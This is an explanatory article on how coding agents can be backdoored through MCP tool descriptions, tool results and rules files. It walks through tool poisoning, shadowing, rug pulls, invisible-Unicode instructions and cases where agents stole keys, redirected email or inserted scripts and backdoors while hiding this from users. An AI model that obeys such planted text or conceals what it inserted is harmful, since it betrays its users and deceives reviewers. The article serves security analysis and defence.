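# Backdooring language models through their tools: how an added tool can make an agent insert hidden content

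## Agents, tools and backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden way to make a computer system serve somebody other than its user. The system works normally nearly all the time, but when a certain condition is met, it does what the person who planted the backdoor wanted. Researchers studying backdoors in large language models (the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and produce text) have mostly looked inside the model, where an attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the data the model learns from.

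An attacker can also backdoor a language model through its tools, which are programs that programmers give it to search the web, query a database or look up the weather. The model reads a written description of each tool, and models are good at following written instructions. So someone who has never had access to the model can write a tool whose text gets it to slip extra content into the code or prose it produces.

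### One request, start to finish

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. A coding agent reads and edits the files of a software project and can usually run commands. The client, such as Cursor, Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is the program that builds the model's input and carries out its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, explains the loop with an example in which a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

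The client first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. The user's sentence is a small part of this and comes last, after Codex's own instructions, the definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user or the project, and the location of the current folder. Bolin's sample list of tools has a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search and a weather tool that the user has added. The weather tool's definition goes into the context even though a README diagram has nothing to do with the weather.

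The client sends all this to the model, which produces either a final message for the user or a request to call a tool. Here it requests a shell command that prints the README. The client runs the command (some clients require the user's permission first), appends the call and its output to the context, and sends the longer text back to the model. The model can then request more files, or write the diagram into the README through another call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls to answer one message. Each new context starts with an exact copy of the last one, which saves computation. Anything that enters the context therefore stays there until the conversation gets so long that Codex condenses it.

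The loop stops when the model writes a message, such as "I added a diagram", instead of a tool call. By then the model has written both the changes to a file and a reply about the file. Bolin says that the main output of a coding agent is often the code. The loop itself doesn't require the model to mention in its reply everything that went into the file.

### What the tool's author writes

The weather tool in Bolin's example reaches Codex through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it at Anthropic, which released it in November 2024. Before MCP, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source needed its own custom connector. With MCP, a developer can write one server (a program that offers tools) that any client supporting the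 protocol can use. OpenAI and other companies quickly adopted it. According to *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), more than 16,000 MCP servers were publicly available by August 2025, most of them community-made.

A server can run on the user's own machine or on somebody else's. The client requests a list of the server's tools, and according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the application merges the lists from all connected servers into a single registry for the model. (The protocol's documents call the whole application a "host" and the component inside it that talks to one server a "client".) Applications with many servers can load tool definitions progressively instead of all at the start. In July 2026 the protocol's maintainers removed sessions, so each request is now handled independently (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but the model still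 learns what a tool is for by reading its description.

The model reads each tool's definition. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition has a name, a description of what the tool does, and an input schema, which lists the parameters the tool accepts and can describe each one. It may also include a title and icons for display to people, and annotations about how the tool behaves, which clients must treat as untrusted unless they trust the server. A server can change its tools after the user has connected it, and should then notify clients that have asked to hear about changes.

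A tool's author writes its name, description and parameter list. *MCP Tools*, by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, shows this with a toy tool that adds two numbers, built with the Python framework FastMCP. The framework takes the tool's name from the Python function's name, its description from the short comment under the function's first line, and its parameter list from the function's arguments. The user supplies a web address or a launch command in a settings file. The client may add a little, such as a prefix on the name to show which server the tool belongs to. When the model calls the tool, the author's program produces the result, which also goes into the context.

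The model cannot check a tool's name, description or parameters against the program behind them. As Zhao and colleagues put it, a model understands tools through "their declared metadata rather than their actual implementation". Bolin's weather tool, for example, is named as a forecast tool and takes a latitude and a longitude, but its description says it gets weather alerts for a US state. The mismatch is surely innocent. A person might notice it and wonder which is right, but the agent's loop runs either way.

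### Two places to put a backdoor

Researchers define a backdoor by three parts: a trigger, a hidden behaviour that the trigger sets off, and normal behaviour the rest of the time. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) gives the textbook example. An attacker targets a model that sorts text into positive and negative by adding training examples in which text containing a rare string, such as "cf", is always labelled "negative". The trained model sorts ordinary text correctly but labels anything containing "cf" as negative. The normal behaviour hides the backdoor, because an owner who tests the model on ordinary inputs sees nothing wrong.

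A bit of notation makes it easier to say where a backdoor sits. Let $C$ be the context and $w$ the weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how a model responds to a context. The model's output $y$ is then a sample:

$$y \sim M(C; w)$$

"Sample" because the model assigns probabilities to possible outputs and the software draws one, so the same context can lead to different outputs on different runs. This is why experiments on attacks usually report a success rate. In an agent the context grows with each step. If $y_t$ is the tool call that the model makes at step $t$ and $r_t$ is the result, then

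$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus y_t \oplus r_t$$

where $\oplus$ means joining texts end to end. The starting context $C_0$ holds the client's instructions, the tool definitions and the user's request. An outside tool author therefore writes a piece of $C_0$, plus $r_t$ whenever the model calls that author's tool.

A training-time backdoor changes $w$. The attacker can do this by poisoning the training data or by editing the weights of a finished model directly, and researchers have shown both. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) goes a step further along the direct route and tests whether a general-purpose language model can write the weight edits itself from a plain-language request. (The survey by Liu and colleagues files weight editing under "inference-time threats", since it needs no training. If the question is what the attacker changed, though, it belongs with $w$.)

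A tool backdoor changes $C$ but not the weights $w$, which stay as the developer shipped them. The attacker puts text $p$ in a tool definition or a tool result, and the output comes from $M(C \oplus p; w)$. An earlier attack targeted *customised* models, which are standard models that someone wraps in their own prompt and offers to others. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024) placed the backdoor in that prompt, as an instruction to behave differently whenever the input contained a certain word, sentence structure or meaning. A tool's text can state a condition in the same way, or the condition can be that the tool is connected, although that stretches the word "backdoor" somewhat.

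How close are the two? An attack on training data from 2023 gives an unusually direct comparison, because its authors defined their backdoor in terms of a prompt that isn't there. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, wanted a model that, on a chosen kind of request, responds as if someone had added an instruction $p$ to it. With $w'$ for the poisoned weights and $x$ for the user's request, the aim is

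- $M(x; w')$ behaves like $M(x \oplus p; w)$ when $x$ fits the trigger,
- $M(x; w')$ behaves like $M(x; w)$ when it doesn't.

One trigger was any request for Python code, and the hidden behaviour was to include a fixed, harmless print statement in the program. Another trigger was any discussion of Joe Biden, with an instruction to be subtly more negative.

For the Biden case they also put the instruction openly into the input, which amounts to changing $C$, and compared this with poisoning the weights. Their victim was Alpaca 7B, a small open model, and they poisoned 520 of its roughly 52,000 training examples. The clean model gave negative answers to 0% of 200 test questions. This rose to 11% with the instruction in the input, and to 44.5% with poisoned weights and no instruction. But text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model with clean weights, reached 44% with the instruction in its input.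 Yan and colleagues attribute the gap between the two models to how well each follows instructions. That seems right, and it is bad news for users of tools. The backdoor in the context was weak partly because Alpaca was weak at following instructions, and developers have worked hard on instruction-following since 2023. The experiment used one-off questions and no tools, so it doesn't show how often a present-day agent would obey a tool's text.

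### What the attacker controls

The attacker here controls one tool, which the user has chosen to connect. The attacker has no access to the weights, the training data, the client or the user's messages. Zhao and colleagues make nearly the same assumptions. Their attacker fully controls an MCP server's code and public documentation and follows the protocol, while the user, the client and the model are honest and the model has no backdoor of its own.

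There are three ways to get into this position.

The attacker can publish a malicious tool and wait for someone to use it. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) tested this with a weather server that contained malicious code. The sites that list MCP servers accepted the upload, and the paper concludes that they lacked strict audits.

The attacker can take over a tool that people already trust. In one scenario from *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, a developer installs a calculator that passes review. Six months later, someone breaks into the maintainer's account and edits the tool's description to include instructions for stealing credentials. The developer, who has already approved the tool, never sees the change. In another scenario, the web domain of a trusted server expires, an attacker buys it, and every client that used the old server now connects to the attacker's.

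A tool's author can also make a harmless tool malicious through an update after the user has inspected it. Security practitioners call this a rug pull. Zhao and colleagues point out that some installation settings fetch the newest version at every launch.

Some related attacks fall outside this threat model. An attacker can write hostile text on a web page or in a bug report and wait for a legitimate tool to fetch it. Gumbley and Ryan warn in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that attackers can also use rules files, the standing instructions that a coding agent reads when it starts work. These attacks exploit the same tendency of agents to follow whatever is in the context. But a tool's author gets text into the context from the start of the session, often before the user has typed anything.

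### Hostile code and hostile text

A tool is also a program, so it can do harm without any help from a language model. Zhao and colleagues split each tool into its metadata (name, description, parameters), its internal logic and its return value. Hostile logic is ordinary malware, and if the server runs on the user's machine, its code can read files or install something as soon as it starts, before the model reads anything. According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox, which limits what shell commands can touch, doesn't cover MCP tools, so they have to enforce their own limits. Honest developers can also write insecure tools. Beretta and colleagues cite a March 2025 analysis in which 43% of the MCP servers tested had flaws that let an attacker run commands.

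All of that is serious, but it is an old problem with familiar remedies. The subject here is the other case, in which the tool's program may work as advertised but its text gets the model to do the harm. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how this happens. The server returns definitions with instructions embedded in them, the client stores them without validation, and the model reads them together with the user's request. This is prompt injection, in which the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. When the text is in a tool's description, parameters or results, the attack is usually called tool poisoning.

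An attack counts as a code attack if the harm would still happen when no model reads the tool's text. The tampered calculator in *MCP-38* is a text attack, because its new description does nothing until a model acts on it. The same catalogue includes a code attack in which a maintainer adds usage tracking that quietly collects people's API keys (the passwords that programs use for online services). The expired domain could be either, depending on what the buyer decides to serve. Some attacks combine code and text, such as a program that controls when it returns a hostile result, but they count as text attacks if the harm has to pass through the model.

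A remote server's code runs on the provider's computers and can't edit a file on the user's laptop, but its text can reach a model that can edit the file through the client's own tools. A weather service with no permissions on the laptop could therefore indirectly change what goes into the user's program. Developers also tend to have broad access to their machines and the systems they build, and Gumbley and Ryan point out that a compromised assistant can use that access to move from the developer's machine into production systems.

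## How a tool's text becomes an instruction to the agent

Suppose a developer connects a formatting tool to a coding agent. The tool tidies the spacing and line breaks in source files, as advertised, and its code does nothing else. But in the tool's description, its author has also asked the agent to put a fixed, harmless comment at the top of every new file without telling the user. New files in the project may then start with a line that the user never asked for.

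### From the server to the context

When the client connects to the server, it fetches the formatting tool's definition, including its description, and passes it all to the model. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that a description is free text, with no limit on its length or content. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of eleven frameworks (libraries that programmers use to build agents) and found that all of them pass the description to the model word for word, without checking it. When they reported the problem to LangChain, one of the most popular frameworks, its maintainers replied that the library is supposed to pass on exactly what the server supplies.

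Say the developer now asks for a new module that parses dates. The client assembles this starting context:

| Part of the context | Before connecting the tool | After connecting the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Client's instructions | How to work, which folders to edit | The same |
| Tool definitions | A shell and a file editor | A shell, a file editor and the formatting tool, whose description (in paraphrase) covers how to format a file, then asks for a fixed comment in every new file and for no mention of it |
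| Project's standing instructions | Names and layout of files | The same |
| User's request | Write a module that parses dates | The same |

In the earlier notation, the client used to start from $s \oplus u$ and now starts from $s \oplus p \oplus u$, where $p$ is the formatting tool's definition, $u$ is the request and $s$ is everything else.

The added text makes the agent insert the comment only when it creates a file. This happens when the developer asks for a new module, or for tests that the agent puts in a new file. It doesn't happen when the developer asks what an error message means or asks for a bug fix in an existing file. Even when the developer asks the agent to format an old file, which is the tool's actual job, the agent calls the tool and no comment appears. A developer who tried out the tool on a few existing files would therefore see only its normal behaviour. Disconnecting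 the tool keeps the added text out of future conversations, but the comments already inserted stay in the files.

Some clients now load a tool's full description only when the model needs the tool. Anthropic's agent software does this by default with a feature called tool search. The model sees a summary of the available tools and searches for the ones it needs. The client then loads up to five full definitions, which stay in the context until the client condenses the conversation. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot has a similar feature, with a setting that makes the client load a server's tools every time. With tool search, the formatting tool's description might have no effect on the date parser, because the agent hasn't looked for a formatter yet. Once it has, the description can affect every later request in the conversation. Tool search therefore reduces the exposure, but it matches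 searches against names and descriptions that the tool's author writes. Anthropic also notes that with fewer than about ten tools, it is usually faster to load everything at the start.

### Documentation and commands

A model has to follow some of the instructions in tool descriptions for the tools to work properly, which rules out the obvious fix of treating descriptions only as information. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the description of a real tool that finds financial news. The description tells the model to supply a company's stock ticker, such as AAPL for Apple. A model that ignored this instruction would call the tool with the wrong input.

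The protocol's documents encourage this use of descriptions. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, for example, that if a shopping tool's baskets expire after 24 hours, the description should say so, so that the model can consider this when deciding whether to create one. A server can also supply general instructions on how to use its tools together. Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends putting these in the system prompt, where the client's own instructions go. A server's author is therefore supposed to influence what the model does, and the protocol would be much less useful otherwise.

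Even honest tool authors break a rule that limits a description to instructions about its own tool. Shaikh and Montaruli ran a simple scanner over 125 harmless descriptions from public servers. It flagged nine, and six of those had only named a neighbouring tool, for example as a better choice for a certain job. Li and colleagues found popular, harmless tools whose descriptions contain commands in capital letters telling the model to always use them.

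The formatting tool has the same problem. An honest author might want the agent to run the tool on every new file, which already means telling the agent what to do when the user has asked for something else. An instruction to add a comment to every new file has the same form. The request for silence looks more suspicious, but an honest author could also ask the agent not to paste pages of formatting output into its reply. The two cases differ in whether the user would want the result, which the wording alone doesn't show.

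Shaikh and Montaruli found that some recent models refused most of their hostile tool descriptions, although others often followed them. A model has to judge which text to obey, because its context contains no dependable marker that separates instructions from data. Conventional secure systems, by contrast, keep program code apart from data by design. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), the delimiters and labels that developers put around untrusted text are useful but do not create a hard boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise calls most current methods for separating instructions from data "best-effort heuristics".

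Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside the models to find out why the labels work so poorly. Each stretch of a model's input carries a tag for its role, such as user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. A model should use tool output as information without obeying it. To test whether models keep track of these tags, Ye and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict which role it has assigned to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so the probes could not learn to recognise a role by its style.

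The researchers then tagged text written in the style of a user as tool output. If the models went by the tags, the probes should have classed it as tool output, but in three of the models they gave it a 79% to 88% probability of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secret data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probes measured the least confusion about roles and 70% when they measured the most. This is a correlation, but a related test on text that imitated a model's reasoning suggests that style is a cause. When the researchers reworded that text to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

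These experiments tested user messages and tool outputs, not tool descriptions. An attack through a description is probably easier, because the model is supposed to take guidance from descriptions and the text doesn't need to sound like the user.

### Two experiments with Cursor

The two best-known demonstrations, both using Cursor, come from *MCP Security Notification*, which the agent-security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. It introduced the term "tool poisoning attack".

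In one experiment, the researchers wrote a tool that adds two numbers but also accepts a piece of text as a third input. In the tool's description, they wrote that it would work only if the model read certain private files and put their contents in the third input. They also instructed the model to talk about the mathematics of addition and not mention the files. When they had Cursor's agent use the tool, the agent read both a settings file that can hold passwords for other services and the private keys a developer uses to log in to other machines, and it passed them to the tool.

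The addition program couldn't access these files through the protocol, but the agent could read them with Cursor's own tools, and a tool's inputs go to the server that provides it. The input schema included a field for the stolen data, and the description gave the model a reason to fill it in. The program still added the two numbers correctly.

The other experiment used two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a hostile one that again had an addition tool. This time, the addition tool's description was about the email tool. It contained a claim that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address, with the real recipient named in the body of the message. It also contained an instruction not to mention this. When the user asked Cursor's agent to email someone, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address. According to Invariant Labs, the address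 appeared in the inputs to the email tool, but the agent mentioned the change nowhere else in the log.

Invariant Labs reported successful runs but gave no success rate, so its experiments show that such attacks could work on a widely used product in 2025, but not how often. Both Cursor and the models behind it have changed a lot since.

### A tool that nobody calls

In the email experiment, the user had no numbers to add, so the agent had no reason to call the addition tool. The attack worked because the addition tool's description was in the context when the agent wrote its call to the email tool, and it would have worked even if the addition tool's program had been empty.

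The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Jumping the line*, calls this "line jumping", because the hostile text reaches the model before the security checks take place. Its researchers wrote a description for a tool that supposedly reports on the user's computer. They claimed in it that the computer ran an unusual operating system on which every command needed a prefix, and they misstated what the prefix did. It would have let any account on the machine read and change the files in the user's home folder. The description also listed kinds of questions for which the model should add the prefix without calling the tool. The clients and models that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other tools.

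This gets around two protections that people might expect from the protocol. A client can ask for the user's permission before it calls a tool, but a tool's description can influence the model even if the tool is never called. The protocol also keeps servers apart, so a hostile server can't send anything to a trusted one. But the same model reads text from both, and it can follow the hostile server's instructions using the trusted server's tools. Trail of Bits says an attacker might use this, for example, to make a model put subtle weaknesses into the code it suggests, but it reports no test of that use.

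Researchers usually call it shadowing when one tool's text changes how the agent uses another tool. (*MCP-DPT* (2026) instead uses "tool shadowing" to mean that a hostile tool copies the name and description of a trusted one.) The formatting tool is a mild case of shadowing. The agent writes the date parser, including the comment, with the client's own file editor, which the developer has every reason to trust. A record of the session would contain calls to the file editor but none to the formatting tool, unless the agent also formatted something.

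*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves, in a computer-checked model of the email attack, that blocking calls to any server that has supplied suspicious text is not enough. The block doesn't stop the attack because the email leaves through the trusted server. The paper compares an agent with a reference agent that does only what the user asked, and counts the agent as insecure if an attacker can learn something from it that the reference would not have revealed. In the email case, the attacker receives mail whose content depends on the user's message, while the reference sends mail only to the intended recipient. The model simplifies email by giving each recipient a separate sending tool, but the conclusion doesn't seem to depend on that.

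### Tools that get themselves called

An attacker may also want the agent to call the hostile tool, for instance to collect data from other tools. Li and colleagues studied this kind of interference between tools. They describe an agent's choice of tools at step $i$ as

$$T_i = \mathrm{select}(S_i, D)$$

where $S_i$ is the context so far and $D$ is the set of *all* the tools' descriptions. Adding one tool therefore changes the input to every later choice, including choices between tools that other people wrote.

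An attacker can use this, as Li and colleagues showed with a financial news tool that needs a stock ticker. They added a tool that offered to turn company names into tickers, and the agent called it just before the news tool, even though the model, GPT-4o-mini, already knew the tickers and could use the news tool without help. The new tool's description just offered to do something that looked useful at that point, and contained no strange orders. Once the agent called the tool, it could receive part of the task and influence the next step.

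Li and colleagues then built a program that automatically writes such helper tools and tests them. They ran it against 66 real tools from the LangChain and LlamaIndex collections. For 75% of these, they could get an agent to call the hostile helper before or after the real tool. Among those, the helper could collect information from the real tool's work in 72% of cases and corrupt its results in 68%. The 66 real tools were the targets of the attack, and most had ordinary requirements that a helper could offer to meet.

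This attack is harder to spot than shadowing because the helper's description can look completely reasonable, but easier because the helper has to appear in the record of calls. Calls to a formatting tool would draw little suspicion, though, since developers expect an agent to run one whenever it changes a file.

### What a tool returns

A tool's results also go into the context, and Shaikh and Montaruli found that frameworks don't check them any more than they check descriptions. The formatting tool could have an innocent description and put the request for a comment in its result instead, next to the tidied code. The request wouldn't affect files the agent had already created, but from then on it would be in the context like any other request. *MCP-38* counts this as shadowing too, because a result that stays in the context can change how the agent uses other servers' tools.

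Zhao and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking tool. The agent books the flight the user wanted, and the tool returns a confirmation along with an instruction to book a particular hotel. An honest tool's results can look much the same, because results, like descriptions, are partly meant to tell the model what to do next. For example, the MCP specification says that when a call fails, clients should show the model the error message so that it can correct its input and try again. The specification also says that servers must clean up their outputs, which a hostile server won't do, and that clients should validate results before passing them to the model. It's hard to see how a client could check ordinary prose for hostile meaning without making the same judgement that the model has to make.

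Unlike a tool's description, its results can change from call to call, because the tool's program writes each one and can make it depend on the input. Li and colleagues built a helper for a YouTube search tool that normally put search terms into the right format, as promised. If the search mentioned a certain election candidate, the helper's server returned terms about a scandal instead, and the agent searched for those. The trigger was on the attacker's server, so a user could not have found it by reading the tool's description.

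The agent in that example asked for search terms and used the ones it got, so it didn't obey a hidden instruction either. A formatting tool could also work without one, by returning the tidied file with the comment already at the top for the agent to save. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that even if a model could perfectly separate instructions from data, hostile data could still affect what the agent does, for example through the inputs it passes to its tools.

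### Descriptions that change after approval

A developer could read the formatting tool's description before connecting it, find nothing wrong, and still end up with the comment, because the tool's author can add the request later in a rug pull. The protocol allows such changes because legitimate servers also add tools and improve their descriptions. Since July 2026, clients can keep a copy of a server's tool list instead of fetching it again each time, but the server sets how long the copy stays valid (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When the copy expires, the client fetches the server's current list.

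Invariant Labs used WhatsApp to demonstrate that a server can change a tool's description after the user has connected the tool. The programmer Simon Willison describes the attack in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025). The researchers connected an agent to a real WhatsApp server and to a second server with a tool that supplied a fact of the day. The second server later replaced that tool's description with instructions for the agent to send the user's earlier WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number. Some clients at the time showed a description when the user first connected a tool, but didn't tell the user about later changes. Willison also points out that the same weakness exists wherever an agent has tools and reads text from people the user has no reason to trust, not only in MCP.

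Microsoft's incident response team describes how a tool's description could make a company's agent leak data. In its scenario, a finance team connects an agent to an outside service that checks suppliers' bank details, and the team's lead approves the service. Later, a developer at the service changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary that users see. The change adds instructions for the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and include a summary of them whenever it requests a check. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the invoice summary to the service, and the analyst gets a normal answer. The agent has permission to take each step, and Microsoft notes that changing a description can redirect an agent as effectively as changing its system prompt. The scenario is an illustration, but Microsoft says that techniques of this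 kind appeared in 2026 against a growing range of companies' agents.

Approval works badly here because the user approves a server or a tool by name, while the agent acts on the text that the server supplies at the time. The protocol's change notifications don't help much, since the server sends them. When Shaikh and Montaruli raised the issue with the maintainers of MCP's software kit, they replied that protection against rug pulls comes from "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". The maintainers are certainly right about notifications, but for the formatting tool, host-side review would mean that the developer reads the top line of each new file as the agent writes it and questions where the comment came from.

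## How hidden content gets into what the agent writes

The formatting tool's comment would be easy to find, because it sits in plain English at the top of every new file. A more harmful addition would have to get past more scrutiny. Readers look at a finished page or document. Reviewers, who can be people or programs, look at proposed changes before a project accepts them. Scanners are programs that search files for known patterns, such as the usual format of a password. Content that fools one of these can be obvious to another:

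| Where the content hides | Who is likely to miss it | What still reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Characters that do not display | Readers and human reviewers | An editor that highlights them, or a scanner that lists unusual characters |
| Parts of a file that do not appear on the finished page | Readers | The file's raw text |
| Ordinary-looking code with an unwanted effect | Reviewers, and often scanners | A comparison of the change with the request, especially of any outside addresses |
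| Data disguised as something else | Scanners, and reviewers in a hurry | A long constant with no clear purpose, or a record of the files the agent opened |

An attacker may want to hide both the instruction that the agent reads and the content that it writes. In the best-known demonstrations, the researchers hid the instruction thoroughly but left the content visible.

### Characters that do not display

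Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character of text, includes some characters that have no visible shape. For example, zero-width joiners link the parts of some emoji, and other invisible marks control the reading order when a sentence mixes English with Hebrew or Arabic. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a group of invisible characters that can spell out an entire English message.

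*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an attack that uses invisible characters, and the web page contains a live example. One title in its reference list ends with an invisible request for AI models to print some emoji and joke about getting hacked. A model that receives the page's full text also receives this request, while people see only an ordinary title.

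Karliner calls this kind of invisible text fully readable by AI models. Nakibly and Babo, however, thought an AI classifier couldn't judge the raw characters, so they decoded 1,797 invisible passages by hand. The passages came from the README files of the two million most popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Some models probably read such text much better than others, and a client can remove it before it reaches the model.

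Invisible characters are easy for a program to find. According to GitHub (2025), the editor Visual Studio Code highlights them by default. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) introduced an alert for characters that reorder text, which can make code run differently from how it appears. But many of these characters have legitimate uses, so someone still has to decide which ones belong in a file.

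### Text missing from the finished page

People usually write web pages, README files and bug reports in markup, which is text with codes for things such as headings and links. Markup can include comments that stay in the file but don't appear on the finished page. If the formatting tool's comment goes into a Python file, anyone who opens the file can read it. If the agent puts it into a README as a markup comment, people who view the README on GitHub won't see it, but a reviewer who compares the old and new raw text will.

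Styling codes can also hide text. GitHub removes them, but Nakibly and Babo point out that documentation sites, editors' previews and package registries (sites where developers download code) may keep them. A sentence in a README can therefore be visible on GitHub but hidden elsewhere.

Most hidden text of this kind is harmless. Nakibly and Babo scanned about 143 million issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposed changes) and comments posted on GitHub between August 2025 and September 2026. After they filtered out routine markers left by software, 3.4% of these items still had hidden text, mostly notes to human editors, old text and leftover markers. Only 2,281 had hidden text aimed at AI agents, and 43 of those were attacks.

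One of the attacks was in a bug report for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The visible part described a crash, but a hidden comment instructed the agent that checks the project's reports for duplicates to copy an access token to a place where a later step could leak it. In another 374 items, the hidden text steered what agents wrote, for instance by setting the tone of a review or adding promotional text. These items are more like the formatting tool's comment than the thefts are, and there are many more of them.

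When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None of the attacks worked after the researchers removed markup comments from the text. A client can therefore block attacks hidden in comments fairly easily by removing the comments, but this would also remove a lot of legitimate text, because two-thirds of the hidden text aimed at agents came from projects that use it to coordinate their own agents.

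### The Rules File Backdoor

Code in full view can also get past a reviewer who doesn't realise what it does. Pillar Security, the company where Karliner works, demonstrated this in March 2025 with an attack it named the Rules File Backdoor.

The researchers wrote a rules file for Cursor that looked like harmless advice on HTML, the markup language of web pages. In the same file, they used invisible characters to tell the agent to include a script from an outside website in the pages it wrote. They presented this as a security requirement and told the agent not to mention it.

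They then asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page. The agent included a script tag in the page, a line that makes each visitor's browser fetch and run a program from another address. In the scenario, the attacker controls that address. The agent didn't mention the script in its reply to the developer. Karliner also published a video of the same attack on GitHub Copilot.

Anyone who opened the page's code could have read the line, and a developer who had asked for a very simple page might have wondered why it needed a script. But real websites often load outside scripts for maps, payments or visitor statistics, so the line would look ordinary in a longer page. A scanner would have little to examine, because the page contains only the script's address. Whoever controls that address can serve a harmless script during the review and a hostile one later.

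Karliner lists other things an attacker could request, such as weak encryption or login checks that can be bypassed, but demonstrates only the script. (BadSeek, a model with altered weights, adds a similar script to web pages without any hidden instruction in its context.) Karliner gives no attack success rate and claims that the attack leaves no trace in the chat history or coding logs. That claim seems too strong, because the agent had to write the line into a file and a full record of its edits would contain it.

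According to Karliner, neither Cursor nor GitHub accepted at first that its product had a flaw. Pillar told Cursor about the attack on 26 February 2025, and on 6 March Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar sent more details, but Cursor did not change its position. GitHub replied on 12 March, the day Pillar contacted it, that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. It is reasonable to expect users to review a very simple web page, but less so when an agent changes dozens of files at a time.

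On 1 May, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text, and it referred readers to Pillar's research in its announcement. The warning helps people find a poisoned rules file, but it wouldn't flag the page the agent wrote, because a script tag needs only ordinary characters. It also doesn't stop an agent on a developer's laptop from reading the hidden text.

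GitHub's new warning doesn't solve the related problem of visible characters that look just like others. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, discusses this problem in *detecting malicious unicode* (2025). When a reader pointed to the warning, the maintainer replied that it didn't help in this case. GitHub told the maintainer that it was working on a fix.

*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the company Forever Security found a hostile rules file in a customer's Downloads folder in October 2026. The file contained instructions for coding agents to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security said it stopped the agent before any code ran, but couldn't work out how the file had got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code.

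### From rules files to tool descriptions

Pillar's attack used a rules file. A tool's author would have to use a tool description or result instead, but the basic mechanism should still work because both kinds of text usually enter the starting context and can legitimately contain instructions.

The attack success rate might be quite different, though. A guideline on how to write HTML is normal in a rules file but would look out of place in the description of a weather tool, and Shaikh and Montaruli found that some recent models refuse most hostile descriptions. The difference should be smaller for a tool related to web pages, since its author has a plausible reason to mention them.

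In other respects, the tool's author has an easier job. Pillar hid its instructions with invisible characters because a rules file sits in the project, where colleagues can read it and GitHub can now warn about it. The description of a tool on a remote server never becomes part of the project, so reviewers don't see it among the proposed changes and GitHub doesn't scan it. A rug pull would also leave no trace in the project's history.

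A rules file, however, spreads more easily than a tool description, which affects only people who have connected the tool. The rules file reaches everyone who works on the project, and Karliner notes that it often survives when somebody copies the project to start a new one.

Pillar's demonstration is therefore good evidence that a tool's text could make an agent add a script without mentioning it, but weak evidence about how often this would happen.

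### A changed download address

In August 2025, Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* showed that an agent could put a working backdoor into a file that few reviewers read closely. The attack targets a GitHub Copilot feature that lets a project's maintainers assign an issue to the agent. In a public project, anyone can file that issue. Copilot then writes the code and opens a pull request, which the maintainers can accept or reject.

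The researchers built a small web application for the test and filed an issue asking for Spanish and French versions. The issue also contained text that GitHub doesn't display. GitHub removes markup comments before it passes an issue to Copilot, but the researchers found that some other hidden text got through. In this text, they asked the agent to run a script while installing the translation package, and described the script as a security measure that would work only if it stayed secret.

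Copilot added the translations, ran the script and opened a pull request that looked innocent. But the script had also changed one address in the project's lock file, which records the exact version of each outside package the project uses and where to download it. The address now led to a tampered copy of a genuine package. Once the maintainers accept the pull request and deploy the new version, an attacker can send commands to the server. Trail of Bits demonstrated this by using the backdoor to print a system file from the machine running the application.

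A reviewer would expect the lock file to change, because translations require a new package. Programs usually generate lock files, which can be thousands of lines long. The altered address was still in plain text, so a reviewer who checked it could have seen that it was wrong. A scanner could also check that every address in the file belongs to the registry the project normally uses.

The agent ran a command that inserted this backdoor into the file, but didn't write the backdoor itself. Someone checking only the code the model wrote would have found just the translations, while a record of its commands should show that it downloaded and ran a script.

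Other attackers ask for an unwanted feature. Nakibly and Babo found one such case in a small game bot for the chat service Discord. The bot's owner has a coding agent build features that players request. One player requested a new command and, in hidden text, asked the agent to make it award that player a million points and to keep this secret during review. The code for such a command could look normal, so to catch it, a reviewer would have to know which rules the owner wanted.

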